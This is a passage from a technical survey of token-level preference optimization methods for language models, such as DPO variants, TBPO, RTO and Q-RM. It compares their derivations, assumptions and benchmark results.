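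Freezing the token weights after the first 4% of training steps removed most of the method's gain over DPO. With Llama 3 8B and one set of labels, the frozen version won 31.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 30.4% for DPO and 42.6% for the full method. This shows that very early weights are of little use. Freezing the weights at their values from a completed run would be a fairer test of whether they must keep changing.

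*TLRS-DPO* (November 2026) keeps DPO's sum unchanged and adds a penalty for certain tokens in the rejected response. A token's risk score is its log-ratio, with negative values set to zero or moved smoothly towards it. The method penalises tokens whose score exceeds the response's median by a set multiple of the typical distance from that median, and the penalty grows during training.

The version that sets negative values to zero has a flaw. DPO usually makes most tokens in a rejected response less likely, so more than half the scores are zero. The median and the typical distance from it are then also zero, so every token passes the threshold and the penalty applies to any token that has become even slightly more likely.

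### Results on the same models and data

Zhu and colleagues used the same three instruction-tuned models as *Se-DPO* and built preference pairs the same way. Each model generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, selected the best and the worst. The table gives percentage win rates against versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, in that order.

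| Model and labels | DPO | TDPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 / 37.5 | 40.7 / 30.2 / 39.0 | 43.9 / 34.3 / 41.9 | 47.2 / 42.6 / 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 / 46.3 | 41.3 / 36.7 / 42.5 | 42.5 / 40.5 / 45.0 | 50.6 / 43.3 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 / 29.4 | 30.3 / 23.1 / 30.0 | 35.8 / 25.4 / 36.9 | 34.2 / 28.8 / 42.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 / 43.1 | 41.5 / 27.0 / 40.0 | 43.0 / 30.7 / 46.9 | 44.4 / 29.6 / 42.3 |

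TGDPO beats the better of DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy, by up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The first two gains come from the 3B model. With Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM labels, TGDPO gained only 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 1.3 points below DPO on MT-Bench. TDPO scores close to DPO in this table, but this is weak evidence against TDPO because Zhu and colleagues scaled its KL term by 0.01 instead of the original 0.5.

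Se-DPO has the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for the 8B model, but its average MT-Bench rating with ArmoRM labels was 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for DPO. With PairRM labels, it scored 9.62 for writing and only 3.90 for mathematics. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers with ArmoRM labels were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its length-adjusted win rate was still higher, at 47.4% compared with 38.2%. The Se-DPO paper's figures for DPO and TGDPO match the earlier paper's to the decimal, which suggests that the researchers copied them instead of running those methods again.

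TGDPO also appears to be more stable than DPO and SimPO. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. This stability would make it easier to decide when to stop training, but the test covers only one model and one set of labels.

T-REG's results do not belong in the table, even though Zhou and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM. Their DPO model won 46.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which is 5.2 percentage points more than the DPO model in the table. This difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than most of the gains discussed here.

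*TLRS-DPO* reports its own reruns of several competing methods but does not name the base model used for its main results. On AlpacaEval 2, it reports win rates of 62.8% for DPO, 70.2% for TIS-DPO, 71.0% for T-REG and 73.4% for its own method. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 20% of the pairs lowered that method's win rate by 2.9% and DPO's by 8.7%. In a separate test on a subset of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.7%. Accuracy was still 75.1% without the token-level scoring, so the scoring may not account for the whole improvement.

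### What the weights are evidence of

TGDPO, Se-DPO, TLRS-DPO and the trained versions of TIS-DPO all take their scores from models trained on the same preference pairs, so the scores add no new judgements. They may still help by applying patterns from many pairs to the tokens of one, but this assumes that a large log-ratio marks a token that mattered to the judge. T-REG and the prompted version of TIS-DPO add information from a language model's existing associations with words like "harmless" or "correct", and assume that the judges would agree with those associations.

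The methods also disagree about what a score means. The table shows how each one changes DPO's treatment of two kinds of token.

| Method | Low-scoring token in a preferred response | High-scoring token in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO and TGDPO | Raise it less | Lower it less |
| Se-DPO | Raise it more if the score is far from zero | Lower it more if the score is far from zero |
| TLRS-DPO | No change | Lower it more |
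| T-REG | Add a push down | Add a push up |

When a token in a rejected response has become more likely during training, TGDPO treats it as a good token in a bad answer and penalizes it less, while TLRS-DPO treats it as a mistake that the model has become too confident about. Both report gains over DPO, so a better benchmark score is poor evidence that a method's interpretation of these tokens is correct.

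The scores are also partly a matter of convention. *Se-DPO* acknowledges that other divisions are possible and adopts DPO's log-ratios as a practical choice. Zhu and colleagues tried guides with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, which won 34.8% and 41.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The TGDPO models that used them won 42.8% and 43.9%. The researchers take the similar TGDPO results as a sign of robustness, but they could also mean that the exact weights matter little.

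Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would help settle the question, because it would change only the weights' positions. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in which they replaced their weights with random numbers, and the share of safe answers fell to 21%, compared with 74.9% with equal weights. But the random numbers ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If they were drawn uniformly, about a quarter were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction, which the estimated weights never do.

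## A preference probability for every prefix and token

Weighting changes how much each token counts towards a response's score, but the Bradley-Terry model still describes a single choice between two complete responses. The recent *TLRS-DPO* keeps that assumption. Other methods change the preference model itself so that it gives the probability of preferring one unfinished response, or one token, over another. Preference datasets rarely contain judgements of unfinished text, so most of these methods reuse the preference between the complete responses, which causes many of their difficulties.

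### Scoring a half-written response

The need for such scores came from reward-guided generation, which steers a language model without retraining it. At each step, a program appends each of the most probable next tokens to the text so far and runs a reward model on every result. It then favours tokens with a high value of

log π_ref(u | s) + c × R(s + u)

where s + u is the prefix with token u added and c sets the strength of the steering. ARGS, an early method of this kind, used an ordinary reward model trained only on complete responses.

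*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a reward model can give unfinished text any score. The proof treats the score of a text as the sum of its token rewards. The training loss constrains only the sums for complete responses, which leaves far more unknowns than equations. This is the same freedom that reward shaping describes. For example, a reward model could give every unfinished text a score of zero and every complete response the correct score. It would fit the judgements perfectly, but the program would choose every token except the last as if there were no reward model.

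The proof shows what can happen, but a real network might still generalise sensibly from complete responses to partial ones. To test this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of Reddit summaries, left a quarter of them whole and cut the rest at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% on the cut ones. Ten pairs per length is a very small sample, but it gives no sign that the model did better than guessing on cut summaries.

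The result may depend on where the text is cut. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ends a segment just before a token that the language model is unusually uncertain about, since such tokens tend to begin a new idea. On Anthropic's dialogue data, an ordinary reward model ranked text cut at these points almost as accurately as complete responses, and its scores for the two correlated strongly. A finished sentence looks like the short answers the reward model has seen in training, but a half-finished one does not. An ordinary reward model may therefore be good enough for choosing between sentences, but choosing the next token requires a score after every token.

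### Labels inherited from the complete response

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes. For each length i, the loss is

−log σ(R(first i tokens of y⁺) − R(first i tokens of y⁻))

Each prefix inherits the label of the response it came from. The researchers acknowledge that people would find unfinished texts hard to compare, and interpret the score differently. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ of the score difference equals the probability that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. The scores are then no longer arbitrary, but they depend on how the responses in the dataset continue.

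The two-token language shows how this can go wrong. Suppose judges compare responses that open with *a* against responses that open with *b*. If *aa* and *ab* are equally common, judges prefer the response opening with *a* half the time, so *a* and *b* get the same score. If three-quarters of the responses opening with *a* continue with *b*, judges prefer them only 38% of the time. The reward model then ranks *a* below *b*, even though *a* begins the best response.

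Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, prove the same point with a dataset of three comparisons. They propose scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, so *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on which policy will finish the text. In another of their examples, the reference policy's completions of one prefix earn a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, while its completions of another always earn 4. The first prefix is better if later steering can avoid the bad ending. Without steering, its average reward is 0, so the second is better.

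*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids inherited labels. It trains on complete responses but writes the reward as Σ log π_r(u | s), where π_r is a second language model. Because the probabilities from π_r must sum to 1 at every prefix, the rewards of complete responses determine the score of each token. In the two-token language, π_r would assign probability 0.607 to *a* as the first token, as DPO's best policy does. The scores are no longer arbitrary, but only because a mathematical convention fixes them, and it adds no evidence about what judges think of the tokens.

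Training on prefixes clearly helped with one task. When Rashid and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on Reddit summaries, their method earned an average reward of 2.36 from a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a model trained with PPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, their method averaged −0.88 and ARGS averaged −0.97, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Cutting both responses to the same length

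Prefixes can also be used to train the language model itself. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO should not give all tokens equal weight, because early tokens are the most uncertain and influence everything that follows. They call the resulting mismatch between what training rewards and what produces good text the "reward-generation gap". Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, keeps the label and runs DPO as usual.

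The justification is a Bradley-Terry model that scores a prefix by the reward earned so far plus V*, the value of continuing from there. This score equals the sum of the prefix's implicit rewards plus V* at the prompt, by the equation for DPO's implicit token reward. The two responses share the prompt, so that term cancels, leaving the DPO loss with each sum ending at the last token of its prefix. Xiao and colleagues conclude that comparing prefixes leads to the same optimal policy as comparing complete responses. But the proof assumes judgements of prefixes that take into account the value of continuing from them, and the dataset has only judgements of complete responses.

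They therefore tested how often a label still holds after the responses are shortened. They had a language model write new endings for the shortened responses and used a reward model to compare the results with the shorter responses. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the setting. They expect the method to be less suitable for mathematics, where the final answer may decide which response is better.

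With a Mistral 7B base model, POET raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. In a separate safety test, the share of safe responses rose from 45.2% to 82.1%, perhaps because a refusal is usually apparent from the first few words. The gains were less consistent for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but its unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and its Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%.

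Better training of early tokens probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first half of each response, so that the lengths still differed, Mistral's win rate was 17.2%. When they cut both responses to the same length and then kept half, it was 24.9%. SamPO, a method that counters length bias by computing rewards from a random subset of tokens, reached 22.4% without favouring early tokens. Much of POET's gain may therefore come from removing differences in length.

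### A Bradley-Terry model for two tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the preference model to individual tokens. They presented their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), at the machine-learning conference ICML. At a given position, let u⁺ and u⁻ be the tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, and s⁺ and s⁻ the prefixes before them. TBPO assumes that

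P(u⁺ preferred to u⁻) = σ(S(s⁺, u⁺) − S(s⁻, u⁻))

The score S is the action value Q^ref in the TBPO-Q variant and the advantage A^ref in the TBPO-A variant. Like TDPO, both assume that the reference policy will generate the rest of the response.

As in TDPO, Q^ref(s, u) equals β times the token's log-ratio between the best policy π* and the reference policy, plus β log Z(s). If both tokens followed the same prefix, log Z(s) would cancel from the difference between their scores. After the responses diverge, it no longer does. Writing G for the gap between the two log-ratios, the difference is

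β × (G − log w_t), where w_t = Z(s⁻) / Z(s⁺)

The state weight w_t depends only on the prefixes. In TBPO-A, Z cancels within each advantage but leaves a KL term, so log w_t is KL(π_ref ‖ π*) at s⁻ minus its value at s⁺.

In the two-token language with β = 1, the second tokens of aa and ba have action values of 2 and 1, so the probability of preferring the second token of aa is σ(1) = 0.731. Under TDPO's best policy, the log-ratios differ by only 0.566, which alone would give 0.638. The weight is 0.648, and subtracting its logarithm adds the missing 0.434. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the weight stops training from crediting a token with an advantage that its prefix already had.

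Neither version of the weight is easy to compute for a real model. TBPO-Q adds a small network with 1,024 hidden units that reads the language model's final internal state and predicts log Z(s). Training this network does not change the language model. TBPO-A replaces the unknown π* with the current policy π and estimates each KL divergence from a token drawn from the reference policy. If ρ is π's probability for that token divided by π_ref's, the estimate is ρ − 1 − log ρ, and its average over such tokens equals the KL divergence.

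### The two scores make different predictions

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the similar results of the two variants to their estimating the same correction. The formulas agree only when the two prefixes have equal value under the reference policy, as they happen to in the toy example. In general,

log Z(s) = V^ref(s) / β + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

so TBPO-Q's weight also includes the difference in value between the prefixes, which TBPO-A leaves out.

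Suppose the answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra." and "Sydney.", with rewards of 2 and 0. Each answer has three tokens (the city, the full stop and the end marker), and the reference policy almost always follows either city with the other two tokens. The city determines the reward, so the action values differ by about 2 at all three positions, and TBPO-Q predicts a probability of 0.881 that the token from the Canberra answer is preferred at each position. The advantages differ by 2 for the city and by about 0 afterwards, so TBPO-A predicts 0.881, 0.5 and 0.5.

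If judges prefer the Canberra answer 88.1% of the time, the inherited labels favour it at the same rate at every position. TBPO-Q's predictions match those labels. TBPO-A's predictions differ from them at the last two positions, and training would lower the probability of a full stop after "Sydney", although the full stop did not make the answer worse.

### From preference probabilities to a loss

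TBPO trains the policy by matching ratios. The true ratio at each position is the probability of preferring the rejected response's token divided by the probability of preferring the other token. The model's version is

R_θ = exp(−β × (G − log w_t))

with the current policy's log-ratios in G. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, had introduced this approach for complete responses. It measures the mismatch between two ratios with a Bregman divergence. For a convex curve h, the divergence between p and q is the height of the curve at p above the tangent drawn at q:

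h(p) − h(q) − h′(q) × (p − q)

It is zero only when p and q are equal. The true ratio is unknown, but Nguyen and colleagues rearrange the average so that the labels can stand in for it. The loss at one position becomes

h′(R_θ) R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ)

and TBPO averages this over positions up to the end of the shorter response. One choice of h turns it into log(1 + R_θ), the familiar logistic loss. The researchers use a family of curves with two settings, λ and s.

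The TBPO experiments set λ to 0 and s to 4, which gives the loss (R_θ + log R_θ − 1) / 4. When the two tokens have equal scores, this loss and the logistic loss both push the scores apart with a gradient of size 0.5. As the model becomes confident in the right ranking, the size of the logistic gradient falls towards 0, but TBPO's never falls below 0.25. If a comparison always has the same label, no finite gap between the scores minimises TBPO's loss.

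### What the optimality theorem proves

Theorem 4.3 of *TokenRatio* states that a policy that minimises the divergence is the optimal policy for TDPO's per-prefix objective. In the proof, the model's ratio equals the true ratio at every position when the divergence is at its minimum. Multiplying the ratios along a response then gives the same relative probability for each pair of sequences as the optimal policy does, and two policies that agree on all of these relative probabilities are identical.

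The theorem assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, the data cover every possible comparison, the state weights are exact, and token preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Whole-response labels don't guarantee the last assumption, so the theorem cannot show that these labels reveal which tokens people prefer.

The "token-wise optimal policy" is the same as TDPO's optimum, so it is optimal only one token ahead. In the two-token language, it scores slightly below DPO's best policy.

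### Does the model fit the labels?

TBPO pairs tokens by their position, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a judge prefers "Canberra." to "Probably Canberra." because it sounds more confident. At the first position, TBPO sensibly compares "Canberra" with "Probably". At the second, it compares the full stop in the preferred answer with "Canberra" in the rejected one, so training makes "Canberra" less likely after "Probably". The state weight can reduce this effect but cannot align the two answers. TBPO also stops comparing at the end of the shorter response. If the longer response loses because of a mistake after that point, TBPO penalizes the earlier tokens and never trains on the mistake.

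Another problem is that TBPO defines the preference probability of a prefix as the product of its tokens' preference probabilities. The probabilities of the two competing prefixes should add up to 1, since one of them must win, but these products generally don't. Suppose the preferred response's tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 at two positions. Its prefix then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other prefix has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of only 0.54.

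Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss the missing 0.46. If the two token comparisons were independent, 0.46 would be the probability that each response won one of them. A preference dataset has no such mixed outcomes, because one label covers the whole pair. Dividing 0.42 by 0.54 excludes them and gives a probability of 0.778. Multiplying the odds at the two positions, 1.5 and 2.333, gives odds of 3.5 to 1, which is the same probability. The normalized product is therefore the ordinary whole-response Bradley-Terry model with the token scores added together.

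In the Canberra example, TBPO-A's total scores for the two responses differ by 2, which gives the correct whole-response probability of 0.881, but TBPO-A does not fit the inherited labels at each position. TBPO-Q fits those labels but exaggerates the preference between complete responses. It counts the value of the right city three times, so its totals differ by 6 and the probability rises to 0.998. The theorem's proof uses only ratios of products, so it does not need the probabilities to add up to 1. However, the product rule requires a separate judgement of each token, and labels copied from one verdict do not provide that.

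Nguyen and colleagues anticipate the objection that a token can look good locally but lead to a poor response. They reply that TBPO compares progressively longer prefixes instead of isolated tokens, and that the state weight keeps the whole difference between two responses from being attributed to one token. They call the method a "subsequence-level surrogate" and do not claim that improving local decisions is always enough to produce a good response.

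This reply works better for earlier mistakes than for later ones. The state weight depends only on the text before the two tokens, so it is 1 at the first position where the responses differ, since the prefixes there are identical. If a response starts well and goes wrong later, its first distinctive token still receives the full label. Other pairs in which the same opening leads to a good response may correct this, if the dataset contains enough of them.

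### Results on benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data for general instructions and averaged their scores on six benchmarks that cover common sense, factual knowledge and school mathematics. BPO is Kim and colleagues' whole-response method.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 63.82 | 55.59 |
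| BPO | 65.72 | 58.29 |
| DPO | 66.24 | 59.30 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 | 59.66 |
| TDPO | 67.91 | 58.41 |
| TBPO with w_t fixed at 1 | 68.37 | – |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 | 60.95 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 | 60.73 |

Some of the largest gains are in mathematics. TBPO-A solved 79.2% of the school mathematics problems with Llama 3, compared with 74.2% for DPO, and TBPO-Q solved 39.3% with Mistral, compared with 34.9%. The researchers suggest that training on early decisions helps a model set up a problem correctly. In one example, three-quarters of the students have a desktop computer and 20 do not. The model trained with TBPO starts by setting a quarter of the total equal to 20 and gets 80, while the baseline subtracts 20 from 75 and never corrects the mistake.

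With the state weight fixed at 1, TBPO-A keeps half of its 4.26-point lead over DPO on Llama 3, so the weight seems to matter. The half that remains could come from the token-level comparisons, from stopping at the shorter response or from the different loss. BPO, which uses the same family of losses on complete responses, scored below DPO, so the loss alone probably doesn't explain it. POET's results make stopping at the shorter response a plausible explanation. Training DPO on responses cut to equal length would separate the effect of length from that of the token-level model.

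For dialogue, two language models compared each method's answers to 200 held-out prompts with the preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A won 96.0% of the comparisons, TDPO 90.5% and DPO 87.5%. With Llama 3 70B, the win rates were 98.0%, 90.3% and 86.2%. TBPO's answers were also shorter. But the model that had only been fine-tuned won 86.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and 91.5% with Llama 3 70B, so the dataset's answers were easy to beat, which made it hard to distinguish the stronger methods.

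The diversity test used 100 prompts and three measures: the entropy of the model's predictions, the overlap between five answers to the same prompt, and the share of distinct words. Nguyen and colleagues report that TBPO offered the best balance of the three, while TIS-DPO's answers were the most alike. The share of distinct words tends to be higher in shorter texts, which repeat fewer common words, so TBPO's shorter answers may explain part of its advantage on that measure.

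### The claim of greater stability

*TokenRatio* also says in its abstract that TBPO improves training stability. The closest evidence is an appendix experiment with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in 10% of the training pairs. On Llama 3, TBPO-Q's average fell from 70.38 to 67.47 and TBPO-A's from 70.50 to 67.63. Both still scored above DPO and slightly below TDPO, but the competing methods were trained only on the original labels, so the experiment does not show that TBPO tolerates label errors better than they do.

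Tolerance of wrong labels is also different from stable training, which means getting similar results across repeated runs or deteriorating little as training continues. The paper has no training curves or runs with different random seeds. The error margins beside its benchmark scores reflect the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs. TBPO takes about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to train as DPO.

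TBPO may instead be sensitive to how long training lasts, because its loss keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. The experiments all stop after one pass through the data.

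## Separate token-level reward models used in reinforcement learning

TBPO and the variants of DPO train the language model directly on preference pairs. Other methods first use whole-response preferences to train a reward model that scores every token, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on those scores. The policy can learn from new responses it generates, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. But each pair still has only one preference label, so the reward model needs a rule for combining token scores into a response score.

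### Adding, averaging or taking the best token

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up its rewards. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a sum suits tasks where a robot should keep walking as long as possible, but doesn't suit summarization. Their network gives each token a score between 0 and 1, so longer texts tend to have higher totals regardless of quality. They therefore also considered the average, a softened maximum and a softened minimum.

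Suppose one response has two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has three tokens that each score 0.4.

| Rule | Two-token response | Three-token response | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.2 | Three tokens |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | Two tokens |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | Two tokens |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 | Three tokens |

The rule for combining token scores also determines how a preference label affects each token during training. A sum or an average pushes every token score in the preferred response up equally, while a maximum applies nearly all of the push to the highest-scoring token. Yang and colleagues suggest the maximum for writing short prompts that steer a text classifier, where one key word may have more effect than several mediocre ones. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about how judges form an opinion, and the same labels lead to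 different token scores under different rules.

They tested the approach on such prompts and on summarisation, using rankings from automatic quality measures. Because the policy's output changes during training, they refitted the reward model periodically, but only during the first half of training. Stopping the refits halfway saved 25 to 30% of the computation without hurting performance much.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

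Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, took their token scores from a DPO model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model π_dpo on the preference pairs and freezes it. The policy π then writes responses, and PPO trains it with this reward for each token:

β₁ log [π_dpo(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] − β₂ log [π(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)], plus R(x, y) if u is the last token

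The first term is the DPO model's implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. R(x, y) comes from a small whole-response reward model, which the researchers added to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. They set β₁ to 0.05, so a token that DPO made ten times as likely receives a reward of 0.115 from the first term.

They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

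| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO with one reward per sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO with all rewards at the end marker | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO with DPO rewards for shaping only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

Based on the last three rows, the placement of the rewards seems to explain part of the improvement. Moving all the rewards to the end marker lowers the win rates by 5.9 and 7.2 points, even though each response's total reward stays the same.

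In the shaping version, the reward at the last token subtracts all the DPO rewards that the response has collected, so the learned rewards add up to R(x, y) alone. This is potential-based shaping, with the running total of DPO rewards as the potential, so it would make no difference to training with a perfect value network. The DPO rewards probably help because real value networks are inaccurate, and giving part of the expected score early leaves the network less to predict.

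The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one, and each method initialized its value network from its reward model. The two methods also used different learning rates. The scores have no error margins.

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data, and it kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 chose RTO's output over PPO's 67% of the time and over DPO's 61%, in samples of 100. But it also chose the output of the model from before preference training over PPO's 59% of the time, so this PPO run was a poor baseline.

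### What the theory behind RTO assumes

Zhong and colleagues support their claim of sample efficiency with a result about searching for the best response. Suppose each token's reward is its log-probability under some strong model, the vocabulary has A tokens, and responses are H tokens long. A learner that sees only total rewards may have to try all Aᴴ responses. If the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), a learner that sees every token's reward needs at most A^(ξ+1) attempts, because it can abandon any opening that is already too improbable. With A = 2, H = 10 and ξ = 1, the first learner may need 1,024 attempts, while the second needs at most 4.

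The learner in this result receives the true token rewards, which preferences between whole responses do not supply. The saving also depends on how those rewards divide the total among tokens. A token-level reward function that gives each response the same total, but all at the last token, would produce no saving.

A separate theorem covers learning from preferences. It assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with summed token rewards, and that each token's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with limits on the size of the features and weights. The theoretical version of RTO finds the weights that best fit the verdicts and subtracts a penalty from the reward of tokens about which the data are uninformative. It then computes the exact best policy for these pessimistic rewards. Compared with the true best policy π*, the resulting policy π̂ falls short by at most

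2ϱ × (total uncertainty over the tokens that π* produces) − β × (KL(π* ‖ π̂) added up over the prefixes that π* visits)

According to Zhong and colleagues, the first term typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, if the data cover the best policy's responses well enough.

That condition is demanding because the bound adds up uncertainty token by token, while each pair gives information only about the difference between two totals. If each of the six entries in the two-token language's reward table has its own weight, credit can move between the first and second tokens without affecting any verdict, so the uncertainty about the first token never disappears. More data can remove it only if tokens at different prefixes share features, and then the choice of features partly determines how credit is assigned.

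The theorem describes the factor ϱ as growing with the square root of d, but the appendix shows that it also grows exponentially with response length. If responses have up to 100 tokens and the assumed limits keep each token's reward between −0.1 and 0.1, this adds a factor of about 22,000. Worst-case bounds are often loose, but this one cannot explain why an eighth of the data was enough. The practical version of RTO also uses neither fixed features nor pessimism.

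*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a comparable guarantee for a different training procedure. It also assumes linear token rewards, and its bound on the total shortfall during learning grows as the response length to the power of 1.5.

### How Q-RM turns preferences into token scores

Chen and colleagues, who criticised DPO for rewarding line breaks, object to using the same probabilities to write text and to score it. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) is a separate network that takes a prefix s and a token u and outputs a number Z(s, u). It never generates text. The derivation nevertheless treats Z as the logits of a policy φ. If φ* is the best policy under maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the same algebra as for DPO, without the reference policy, gives

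r(s, u) = β log φ*(s, u) + V*(s) − V*(s′)

where s′ is the prefix after adding u. This step is exact.

Chen and colleagues then assume that judges compare average token rewards. For a preferred response of N tokens and a rejected one of M tokens, the values in the middle of each response cancel as before. The value of the prompt does not, because averaging divides it by N in one response and by M in the other. The preference probability becomes

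σ(average of β log φ* over y⁺ − average of β log φ* over y⁻ − δ), where δ = V*(x) × (N − M) / (N × M)

If V*(x) is 20 and the responses have 100 and 200 tokens, δ is −0.1 when the judge prefers the shorter response and +0.1 when it prefers the longer one. The algebra is again exact, but it combines V* from a policy that maximises the sum of the rewards with a judge that compares their averages. The example with two and three tokens shows that the response with the higher sum can have the lower average.

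Calculating log φ requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. To avoid this, the researchers write z for the highest score at a prefix and split the logarithm into two parts:

log φ(s, u) = [Z(s, u) − z] − log Σ exp(Z(s, u′) − z)

They prove that the second part, the logarithm of the sum, lies between zero and the entropy of φ at that prefix. They then drop it, assuming that the best policy is almost certain of each next token and so has entropy close to zero.

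The derivation becomes approximate here because it drops a term. To support this step, Chen and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.078 for Llama 2 70B Chat on school mathematics solutions. But Llama 2 70B Chat is an ordinary language model, and these problems have a fairly predictable form, whereas open-ended writing often allows several good next words. In the two-token language with β = 1, dropping the term reduces the lead of aa over ba in average reward from 0.5 to 0.217.

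The remaining terms are δ and the highest scores z, averaged over each response. Chen and colleagues replace all of them with a constant γ, which they set to 2. With β = 0.2, the final loss is

−log σ(0.2 × [average Z over y⁺ − average Z over y⁻] − 2)

This is a cruder approximation. The exact offset changes sign when the two responses swap places, but the constant does not. If two responses have equal average scores, the formula gives each an 11.9% chance of winning. The constant is better understood as a margin, since the preferred response's average score must be 10 points higher for the formula to give it an even chance. The researchers acknowledge that the true offset varies between pairs, but report that a fixed value worked reliably.

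The result closely resembles the averaging rule of Yang and colleagues, with unbounded scores and a margin. But dropping the sum over the vocabulary removes the constraint that ties DPO's log-ratios to advantages, so Q-RM's loss does not prevent credit from moving between tokens. In the two-token language, Z could match either table A or table B with the same loss. The loss does not require the trained network to approximate a Q-function, though the network may still do so because of how it generalises.

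### Using the scores as advantages

Like DPO's logits, the exact scores Z* determine advantages: subtracting the policy's average score at a prefix gives each token's advantage, apart from the factor β. Chen and colleagues rely on this to simplify PPO. They rescale the scores in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and use

advantage = Z(s, u) − V(s) − KL penalty

where V is a value network that learns to predict Z. Generalized advantage estimation is no longer necessary, and the advantage of a token does not include any rewards for later tokens. If Z already takes account of what a token leads to, this removes a lot of noise. If it does not, the rest of the response cannot correct it.

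The researchers list two weaknesses. First, V should predict the average of Z under φ*, but it learns from the tokens that the policy in training chooses. Second, they also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that has no value network and multiplies each token's update directly by its score. This treats Z as an absolute measure, although training on comparisons gives it only a relative meaning.

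### Q-RM's results

In the main experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model guided a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. For mathematics, nine language models produced a total of 108 answers per problem, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones instead of collecting human preferences. This gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 94,941 for the harder MATH.

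The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single attempt, averaged over the two sets. The policy scored 45.33 after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO's token rewards | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Token rewards of Yang and colleagues | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

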